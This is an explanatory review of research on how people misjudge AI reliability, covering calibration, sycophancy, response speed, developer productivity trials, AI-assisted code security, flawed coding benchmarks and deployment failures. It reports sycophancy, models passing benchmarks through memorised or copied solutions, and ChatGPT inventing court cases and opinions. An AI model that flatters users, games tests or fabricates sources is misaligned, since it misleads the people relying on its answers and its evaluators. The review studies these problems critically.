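Asking a model to state its confidence as a number avoids the vagueness of words. When a well-calibrated model states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions, including science, logic and reading comprehension. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. A user who took the stated figures at face value would therefore overestimate the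 models' accuracy by an average of 9 percentage points.

The average hides errors in both directions. Most models were overconfident on hard logic questions and underconfident on the easier science and reading questions. Psychologists call this the *hard-easy effect* and have long observed it in people. It arises when accuracy falls faster than confidence as questions get harder.

Michael and colleagues designed a test, *LifeEval*, to vary only difficulty, because different sets of questions also differ in other ways. The test gives the model a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the age at death and gives a probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables provide the actual probability.

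| Test | Average stated confidence | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All question sets, all models | 88% | 79% |
| LifeEval, within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| LifeEval, within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| LifeEval, six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% |
| LifeEval, five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% |

The last two rows compare ordinary chat models with *reasoning models*, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. At one extreme, Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80% confidence on average and barely lowered it for harder questions, so its stated confidence contained almost no information.

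Overconfidence is therefore not a fixed property of language models. But good results on life expectancy may not carry over to law or medicine, and the life tables may have been in some models' training data. The models tested date from 2024 to mid-2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. Every prompt in the study also included a request for a number, which few users make.

### Hedges in other languages

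People interpret expressions of doubt according to how those expressions are normally used in their language. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese, and gave each person difficult geography questions in that language and in English. Participants saw only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer.

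Readers relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged openings more in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions were weak, but readers gave the hedges less weight, so the extra hedging may have protected them less than expected.

To estimate the combined risk, the researchers multiplied the chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong by the chance that people rely on it. For GPT-4o, this came to 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The product is only a rough guide, because the error rates came from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia.

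Where "I think" is a routine courtesy, it reveals little about the speaker's doubts, so readers are right to ignore it. They go wrong when they ignore a model's hedge that does reflect a higher chance of error. A phrase that makes English readers cautious may therefore have less effect on readers when translated.

### Warmth, agreement and a human manner

A chatbot's friendliness can affect what people accept, though it has no obvious connection with accuracy. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and either a warm or a neutral chatbot. Each chatbot was wrong on three questions. For example, participants might read that the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror were elephants, when the right answer was dolphins. They could check answers elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

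When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. The researchers had assigned warmth separately from correctness, so tone could not have helped anyone identify right answers. Earlier results reviewed by Yazan and colleagues are mixed. In one study, warmth did not make people more accepting of a chatbot. In another, people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

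Whether participants checked an answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and less on features of the answer. Some checked everything, while others checked nothing. A warm tone may therefore matter most for people who would not have checked the answer anyway.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. It is deceptive because agreement is normally good evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose a user is right on 60% of two-option questions and a model is right on 80%, with independent errors. Both are right with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and both are wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. When they agree, their shared answer is therefore right about 86% of the time (0.48 ÷ 0.56).

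If the model always adopts the user's answer, its agreement is no evidence that the answer is right. The answer is still right 60% of the time, as it was before the user asked. If the model gives in to the user in half of their disagreements, the answers it agrees with are right about 69% of the time. A user who reads "Yes, you're right" cannot tell from one reply how often the model gives in, and is unlikely to investigate. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people failed to fact-check results that confirmed what they already believed. The model's agreement would be stronger evidence if users asked the question without revealing their own answer.

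Chatbots also converse in the first person, often with a name and sometimes with a voice. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that coherent, responsive language leads people to perceive a mind behind it, much as people see faces in clouds, and propose calling this "linguistic pareidolia". Users of ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, already credited it with understanding and empathy based on superficial cues.

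Designers choose whether an AI system has a name or writes in the first person, and these choices carry no information about whether a particular answer is right. Anderl and colleagues (2024), whom Yazan and colleagues cite, found that people considered information more credible in conversation than as static text, and were worse at detecting inaccuracies in it. This is close to the comparison between chatbots and web pages that was missing from the experiments on wrong advice. But conversation differs from an article in other ways besides seeming more human, so the result does not show which part of it people respond to.

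### Speed, and being a machine

People usually answer faster when they are sure, so speed is a reasonable guide to a person's confidence. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) tested whether observers also use speed to judge a machine's confidence. In the first of seven experiments, 113 participants watched a person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, participants rated how confident the decision-maker had seemed, from 0 to 100. They rated faster choices as more confident, and speed affected their ratings of the robot even more than those of the person.

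The robot and the person performed identically, because the researchers had generated their choices and response times by the same method, but participants gave the robot an average rating of 54 and the person 46. The gap persisted when the researchers called the machine a "computer algorithm" and removed the pictures. It was smaller when the task was to judge which of two countries had the larger population (63 against 59), and there was no overall difference when the task was to recognise emotions in faces.

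These ratings measure how sure the machine seemed, and an observer could think a machine was both sure and wrong. But the label also affected what people did. In the fifth experiment, participants made a choice, saw advice, and could then change their choice. When the advice contradicted them, the odds that they switched were about four times as high if it came from an algorithm as if it came from a person.

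Colombatto and Fleming traced the effect to expectations about skill. They first showed participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, then made both equally accurate. Participants still rated the formerly better one as slightly more confident (59 against 55). The label "AI" may work the same way, by reminding people of AI's reputation for accuracy on that type of task. The label is informative where the reputation is deserved, but people cannot use it to tell which individual answers are wrong. In the first experiment, the robot's advantage was largest at the start and shrank as people watched it.

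Chatbots can make a better impression when they reply more slowly. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which answers from the same model arrived after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Participants judged the two-second answers less thoughtful than the slower ones. The sample was 240 people, according to ScienceBlog's *Why a Slower AI Might Actually Feel Smarter to You* (2026). *Worth the Wait?* (2026) adds that nine-second answers also seemed more useful than two-second ones, but that the delay did not change how participants used the chatbot.

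In interviews and comments, participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026), a study of chatbots that display their "thinking", commonly took thinking time as a sign of effort. Those with an expert-style chatbot described more trust in its suggestions. People can find a reason to trust a choice whether it is quick or slow, since speed may suggest certainty and delay may suggest care. But delay is a poor guide to whether a chatbot's answer is right, because it also depends on how busy the servers are and how much text the model generates, and a designer can lengthen it at will.

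### Why training can make models overconfident

Developers usually train a language model on large amounts of text, then have raters compare answers and train the model to be more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If raters prefer assured answers, the model will learn to sound assured. Michael and colleagues suggest that this may increase overconfidence, and Rathi and colleagues cite a similar hypothesis, but neither study tested it. Steyvers and colleagues' results make it more plausible, because their participants placed more confidence in long and sure answers. Raters who did the same would reward length and sureness even in wrong answers. Raters who enjoy being agreed with could reward sycophancy in the same way.

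How tests are scored may also contribute. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even an answer with a tiny chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining, so developers who compete on such tests have a reason to train models that guess.

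The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If each one costs *k* points, then:

Average score for answering = *p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

A model's average score for answering is above zero only when its chance of being right, *p*, is greater than *k* ÷ (1 + *k*), where *k* is the penalty for a wrong answer. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold *t*, a test should set the penalty at *k* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right should then abstain, because answering would score 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average. With a 90% chance, it should answer, because its average score would be +0.6.

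Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both would get 57 of 60 easier questions right, but only 12 of 40 harder ones. One model answers all 100 questions, and the other abstains on the harder 40. With one point per correct answer and no penalty, the first scores 69 and the second 57. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the first scores 38 and the second 54.

| Scoring | Answers everything | Abstains on harder questions |
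|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 69 | 57 |
| 3 points off per wrong answer | −24 | 48 |

Some tests already penalize wrong answers. Until 2016, the SAT, an American college entrance exam, took off a quarter point for a wrong answer to a five-option question. That sets *t* at 0.2, which is the chance of guessing right. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge for language models, takes off a full point, which sets *t* at 0.5.

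A penalty encourages abstention only when the answerer's confidence is roughly right. A model that is 80% confident but right 60% of the time would answer under the three-point penalty and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. That loss gives developers a reason to correct the overconfidence, but announcing a penalty does not correct it. The same applies to people. Marcoccia and colleagues' payments for film questions also set *t* at 0.5. Participants with AI had average confidence well above that when no money was at stake, so they would have thought most answers worth the risk.

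The rule only separates answers above the threshold from those below it, so a model that is 76% sure can use the same emphatic wording as one that is 99% sure and receive the same score.

### What users come to think of their own ability

An AI's confidence can also change how sure people are of themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgements followed the AI's expressed confidence. People who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after it was gone. Feedback during the task reduced the effect but did not remove it.

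Koch suggests that explanations have a similar influence, because readers can easily mistake having read a fluent explanation for having understood it. Steyvers and colleagues measured readers' confidence in the model's answer, not in their own understanding, so their experiment does not test Koch's suggestion. Koch also notes research in which explanations improved people's judgement by showing them where their reasoning differed from the model's.

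Koch makes a stronger claim, that AI removes the usual link between skill and self-assessment. This link is known as the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, the finding that people who perform worst on a task overestimate their performance most. Koch's main evidence is a pair of studies by Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in which 246 and 452 people solved logic problems of the kind used in law school admissions. In the first study, AI raised scores by about three points over a normal baseline, but participants overestimated their scores by about four points. With AI, the difference in overestimation between weak and strong performers shrank or disappeared.

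When people all overestimate their scores by the same amount, their self-ratings can still track their performance. Suppose two people score 8 and 16 out of 20. If each overestimates by four points, they rate themselves at 12 and 20, so their ratings differ by as much as their scores do. If their ratings were unrelated to their scores, both might guess 16. The weaker performer would then overestimate by eight points and the stronger by none, which is a steep Dunning–Kruger pattern. A flat pattern of equal overestimation therefore suggests that people's ratings track their AI-assisted scores but are too high. Alternatively, the AI may have brought the scores so close together that there was little difference for the ratings to track.

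A narrower version of the claim is more convincing and closer to Koch's own model. He proposes that people judge themselves by the quality of what they produce, which now depends partly on AI. Their self-ratings could then match their assisted work but be a poor guide to what they can do alone. Koch cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students that shows how much assisted and unassisted performance can differ. Students who practised with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than a control group during practice but 17% worse once they lost access to it. A version of the tutor designed to protect learning largely avoided the harm.

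Those figures show that assisted work can be a misleading measure of skill, but not how many people it misleads. To test that directly, researchers could ask regular AI users to predict their score on a test without AI, then have them take it unaided. Koch acknowledges that the direct evidence covers few kinds of task and needs replication in areas such as coding, writing and clinical work.

Overestimating their own ability could also lead people to rely too little on AI. In a study of 249 people by He and colleagues, which Koch cites, those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations that they should have accepted. Gaining confidence from working with an AI might later lead someone to overrule it when it is right.

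## Do developers and other AI professionals misjudge AI too?

Professional programmers seem better placed than most people to judge an AI system, because they know their subject, many use the tools every day, and they can run the code to see whether it works. But they can't learn from running the code how long the task would have taken without AI, or whether the program has a security flaw that no attacker has found yet, so they get little more feedback on those questions than other users do.

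### Slower work that felt faster

In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether developers can tell how much AI speeds them up. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

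The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated the reduction at 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

The developers recorded their own hours, so they knew roughly how long each task had taken, but they misjudged how long it would have taken without AI. Suppose a task takes 119 minutes with AI. Going by the measured average, it would have taken 100 minutes without AI, but a developer who believes AI saved 20% must think it would have taken about 149. Because developers do each task only once, nothing in their ordinary work would correct that belief.

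The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the time tasks took, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they were wrong about whether AI would help. Outside experts did no better. The researchers described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists and offered them money for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the machine-learning specialists by 38%.

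The work may have felt faster because developers spent their time differently. Screen recordings show that with AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. Some said working with AI took less effort. They may have mistaken less effort for less time, although the trial did not test that explanation.

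The slowdown could also reflect inexperience with the tools. Willison, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a blog post named after the paper, notes that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor before and suggests they were still learning. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that some earlier studies had found speedups among developers with no more experience of their tools. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of Cursor use, though the one developer with more than 50 hours' experience did work faster with AI. Inexperience would not explain why the developers thought they were faster.

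### What later measurements changed

AI coding tools improved quickly after the trial. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The table compares its results with the beliefs and measurements from the first trial.

| Source of estimate | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast, early 2025 | 24% shorter | |
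| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% shorter | |
| Measured, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Measured, original developers, later experiment | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Measured, new developers, later experiment | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the experiment alone does not establish a speedup. METR still considers it likely that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because some developers and tasks were missing from the data. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

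An experiment can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true average saving is 15%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment will find a saving of only about 9%.

This correction depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do. They could still be right about which tasks benefit most while overestimating the benefit. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more developers, and had trouble measuring the time of developers who ran several AI agents at once. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) re-analyses the data to try to allow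 for the missing tasks and developers, and estimates a speedup of about 20%. But the author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large effect and does not present the figure as a best guess.

Developers report much larger gains. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI, which would mean 67% less time. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. Value can rise less than speed because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building a dashboard their project hardly needs.

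The survey answers may not be reliable. METR designed two of the questions about value to produce roughly equivalent answers, but they did not. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures, and METR was confident that the two whose public work it could inspect had overstated their gains. However, the gap between the survey answers and the speedups measured in the experiments does not by itself show that respondents were exaggerating, because they were not the developers in those experiments and many were using newer tools. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents may also have been unusually keen on AI.

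The claim that AI slows experienced developers down is therefore doubtful for current tools, but the finding that they misjudge its effect on their speed has held up better. Even at the most favourable end of the early-2025 confidence interval, tasks took 2% longer with AI, so the 20% saving developers reported would still have been 22 percentage points too optimistic. However, the evidence comes from only 16 developers, and METR knew of no other study that had compared reported and measured gains in the same group.

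The later estimate for the original developers, an 18% saving, is close to the 20% they had wrongly reported the year before. If the later estimate is right, their old belief has become roughly accurate because the tools improved, not because the developers got better at judging them.

### Do programmers overrate the security of AI-assisted code?

Security is harder for developers to judge than speed, which they can time. A flaw may have no visible effect until someone exploits it, so a program can pass all of its author's tests and still be unsafe.

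In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks that involved security. Thirty-three participants could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and 14 could not. The group with AI wrote secure solutions less often on four of the five tasks. In a database task, 12 of the 33 people with AI left their code open to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters text that the database runs as a command, compared with one of the 14 without AI. When the researchers pooled all five tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference between the groups just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

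On every task, the people with AI were also more confident, on average, that their code was secure. Among those with AI, people who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more than people who wrote secure code, with average trust ratings of 4.0 and 1.5 on a task about restricting access to files. Perhaps trust led people to check less, or perhaps people who knew more about security both wrote better code and noticed more of the assistant's mistakes.

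*Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (2026), which looks back on another early experiment, warns against confusing the claim that AI generates insecure code with the claim that it makes developers ship more of it. Developers can correct or reject the AI's suggestions, and they also write insecure code without its help. Whether they overrate the security of the result is a separate question, since AI could make their code safer while making them more overconfident.

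More recent experiments do not confirm that AI makes code less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers to build part of a web application with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. Working programs averaged 2.07 out of 5 for security with the free version, 2.26 with the paid one and 1.81 without AI. These differences could be due to chance, and all three scores are low. More experienced programmers wrote safer code. Several said they used their own knowledge to check Gemini's suggestions, while one participant trusted its code because they did not know enough about security to see what might be wrong with it.

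*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of overconfidence. In the study, 44 professional developers each completed one Java task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to set up a secure connection to a server, and the other was to let a program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account, with the user's permission. The researchers told all the developers that they would assess the code's security as well as whether it worked.

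Developers with Copilot were much more likely to write working code. In the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But nobody in either group wrote fully secure code. In the connection task, every developer left out the check that a server's security certificate matches the server's name.

Few of them realised that their code was insecure, whether or not they had used Copilot. After each task, the developers said whether they agreed that they had solved it securely. Eight of the 44 disagreed when they had worked without Copilot, and three disagreed when they had worked with it. Copilot had no statistically significant effect on these judgements. The difference is in the same direction as in Perry's results, but the numbers are too small to show that AI made the overconfidence worse.

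The developers also missed an easy way to find some of the flaws. Only two of the 44 deliberately raised security in their prompts to Copilot. Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the saved conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 connections that could have used outdated encryption and added 42% of the missing certificate checks. But it neither corrected nor mentioned several of the flaws in the Gmail programs, so a developer who took its review as proof of security would have been wrong.

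*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, describes a shift in security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. AI assistants tend to leave out protections that nobody requests, so reviewers have to notice what is missing as well as what is wrong. This is harder than checking whether a program runs, and people who must approve a coding agent's actions face the same difficulty.

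### What a test score measures

Besides their own impressions, developers and buyers can look at *benchmarks*, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores can mislead too, although they seem more objective than a programmer's sense of having worked quickly. The model may have seen the questions in training, the scoring may be faulty, or the tasks may have little to do with the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

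The last of these is a problem of *construct validity*, the extent to which a test score is evidence of the ability that people take it to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with a team of 29 experts. One of their examples is GSM8K, which is meant to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning". The model answers school-level word problems, and its score is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones. A high score is evidence of mathematical reasoning only if the problems require it and nothing else distorts the score.

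About 78% of the benchmarks had a definition of what they were supposed to measure, but 48% of those definitions were contested. People understand "harmlessness", for example, in different ways. Only 53% of the articles presented evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Some of these figures depend on judgement, since reviewers who independently assessed the same articles agreed only moderately.

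The choice of questions can also limit what a score shows. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how well it will handle larger numbers. Someone buying a model for engineering calculations could easily overlook this, because both the exam and the job involve mathematics.

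### A faulty benchmark and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of AI coding ability after OpenAI released it in August 2024. Its 500 problems come from real open-source projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. To succeed, its changes to the code must pass all of the problem's tests, which it does not see.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove faulty problems from an earlier version of the benchmark, and three software experts reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 of the remaining problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found material faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description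 did not mention. In one case, a correct solution would fail unless it named a function "get_annotation".

Faults of this kind make models look worse than they are. The audited problems were unusually hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, but it still amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems. If passing any of those 82 required inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

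OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions, which meant that these had been in their training data. Gemini reproduced one problem and its solution from the problem's identification number alone. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-problem benchmark, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. The two faults made each other worse, because a model that could reproduce the original solution could pass tests that rejected other correct solutions.

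OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, also adopted SWE-bench Pro for its public dashboard. The center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says the benchmark gives "a clearer signal of advanced coding capabilities".

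Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. In eight months, the best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents reviewed a set of suspect tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found faults in 200. Experienced engineers examined the same set and found faults in 249. As before, some tests were too strict and some descriptions left out necessary details. But other tests were too lax and passed incomplete solutions, which made models look better than they were. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%.

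A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 passes must have come from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, at least 105 did. Some of those solutions may have been good, but the score does not show which.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unfairly hard, in fact unsolvable, because the instructions were ambiguous or the tests too narrow. OpenAI's two counts are similar, at about 23% and 25%, when tasks whose main fault was lax testing are excluded. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, a problem that better tests would not have fixed.

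Faults that raise scores and faults that lower them do not simply cancel out. A model that is good at guessing what a test requires may outscore one that writes better code. If two models are a few points apart, the difference may therefore reflect the faults more than the models' ability. Testing on a limited number of tasks adds further uncertainty. A small private test on the buyer's own code would avoid some of these problems, provided someone checks the answers carefully.

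Professionals can also be wrong about the conditions of a test. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that some tests they had believed to be isolated had reached real systems.

### When experts expect too little

AI professionals also underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that the median expert in its surveys was probably underestimating recent progress substantially. The institute based this on benchmark results, so contaminated or lax tests could have made the experts look more pessimistic than they were. But overly strict tests have the opposite effect, and a flawed benchmark can still show real improvement.

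People can underestimate how quickly models will learn to solve harder problems and still overestimate how much current tools help. The machine-learning specialists who predicted a 38% time saving in METR's first trial were badly wrong about experienced developers working on code they knew well. A model can also improve greatly at self-contained tasks before it saves much time on a large project with unwritten conventions.

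Evidence of past failures can make people too sceptical. In METR's 2026 survey, its own employees reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR slightly favours the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for their own optimism, but it also considers that they may have given the trial too much weight. A manager who refuses to buy coding tools today because of the trial's 19% slowdown could be making that mistake, since the trial measured early-2025 tools used by developers who already knew their code very well.

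## How does misplaced trust affect decisions to deploy AI?

When an organisation overrates an AI system, its mistake can affect thousands of people who never chose to use the system. A buyer may accept a seller's claims about what the system can do without testing it on their own cases, and managers may then remove staff or checks that would have caught its errors. The system may run for months before anyone notices a problem.

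*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how the British Home Office began cancelling visas on the basis of voice recognition results it did not have the expertise to check. A BBC investigation in 2014 had found international students cheating on English exams by having other people sit them. Educational Testing Service, which ran the exams, then used voice recognition to look for stand-ins. It labelled 58% of 58,459 British tests "invalid" and another 39% "questionable". The Home Office did not ask an outside expert to check these results before it began cancelling the visas of people with "invalid" tests. Experts later put the error rate anywhere from 1% to 30%. If that means the share of accusations that were wrong, between about 340 and 10,000 of the "invalid" tests were genuine. Even before anyone knew the error rate, the fact that the method had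 flagged 97% of all tests should have raised doubts about it.

### Assuming that the system works

Raji and colleagues argue that people who debate AI policy often take for granted that a system works. The researchers call this the *functionality assumption*. Critics make it too when they ask whether a tool is fair, explainable or open to misuse, but not whether it does its job. A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms and should not be on the market.

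According to Raji and colleagues, audits of hiring software focus on the four-fifths rule, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups, and rarely mention whether the software picks good workers. A program that chose applicants at random would tend to pass, because it would select every group at about the same rate.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" challenges the assumption that deployed AI systems work. It classifies 283 cases in which the technology itself failed, drawn from a public list of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies. Some systems attempted the impossible, such as inferring criminality from a person's face. Others were badly engineered. Idaho, for example, set limits on disability assistance with a formula whose builders had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors. Some systems failed when people used them in unplanned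 ways, as when Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of a year's facial-recognition searches.

In other cases, sellers misdescribed the product. Amazon promoted its face-matching software with confidence settings of 80% or 85%. After a civil-liberties group showed that the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots, Amazon said that police should set it to 95% or 99%. At least one police client said it did not know that it should change the default.

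A buyer's own test would catch some, but not all, of these failures. Predictive policing tools learn from crime records, which partly reflect where police patrol. A tool tested against those records could look accurate even if it only predicted where police would record crime.

Before ChatGPT was released, Raji and colleagues called worries about humans losing control of AI "extremely premature". That judgement looks much weaker now that AI laboratories have disclosed tests that reached real systems by mistake. Their question of whether a product works still matters, because a model that does some tasks very well can fail at the one a buyer needs.

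### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can make organs fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Hundreds of US hospitals therefore use a model from Epic, a company that sells electronic health record software, to warn staff which patients may be developing sepsis.

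Hospitals that deployed a sepsis prediction model without testing it trusted that results from elsewhere would hold for their own patients. Health systems often adopt such tools without internal validation, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Wong and colleagues independently tested the first version in 2021, when it was already in wide use. They found, as Raji and colleagues report, that its risk estimates fitted other hospital settings poorly and that it discriminated against under-represented groups.

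Results from other outside tests varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version. The score measures how well the model ranks patients with sepsis above those without it, and guessing would score 0.5. The same product looked useless in one study and fairly good in another. Some of the variation may come from how researchers defined sepsis or counted predictions, but a hospital could not tell from the published range what score the model would get there.

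In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which it trains on each hospital's own data. In a study of 227,091 hospital stays across four health systems, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92. But its usefulness still depended largely on the hospital, and only a small share of its alerts were correct.

A model can score well and still be a poor alarm because most patients do not have sepsis. If 50 of 1,000 patients develop it, and a model catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others, it will raise 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its alerts will be right. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alerts but miss more cases.

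A hospital can run the model on past records before showing any alerts to staff, but it needs enough cases. To estimate the share of sepsis cases that the model catches to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it needs about

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96 patients with sepsis

If 5% of patients develop sepsis, that means about 1,900 admissions. A large hospital could collect that many records quickly, while a small one might have to pool its records with other hospitals or rely on their results.

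It is also unclear how highly the hospitals thought of the model. Clinical guidelines strongly recommend screening for sepsis, and according to the study of the second version, these guidelines led to the broad adoption of automated tools. A hospital that needed some form of screening and already used Epic's records system might have switched on the model without believing it was especially accurate.

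### Citations that nobody looked up

A lawyer can adopt an AI tool without going through a purchasing committee, and misplaced trust in it can do damage within a single filing. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury case against an airline, lawyers with limited access to federal case law used ChatGPT for research. Their filing cited at least six judicial decisions that did not exist, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about such errors. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

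People have continued to check AI with AI despite three years of publicity. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in which a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. In February 2026, the judge entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost because of the lawyer's conduct. In October, she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

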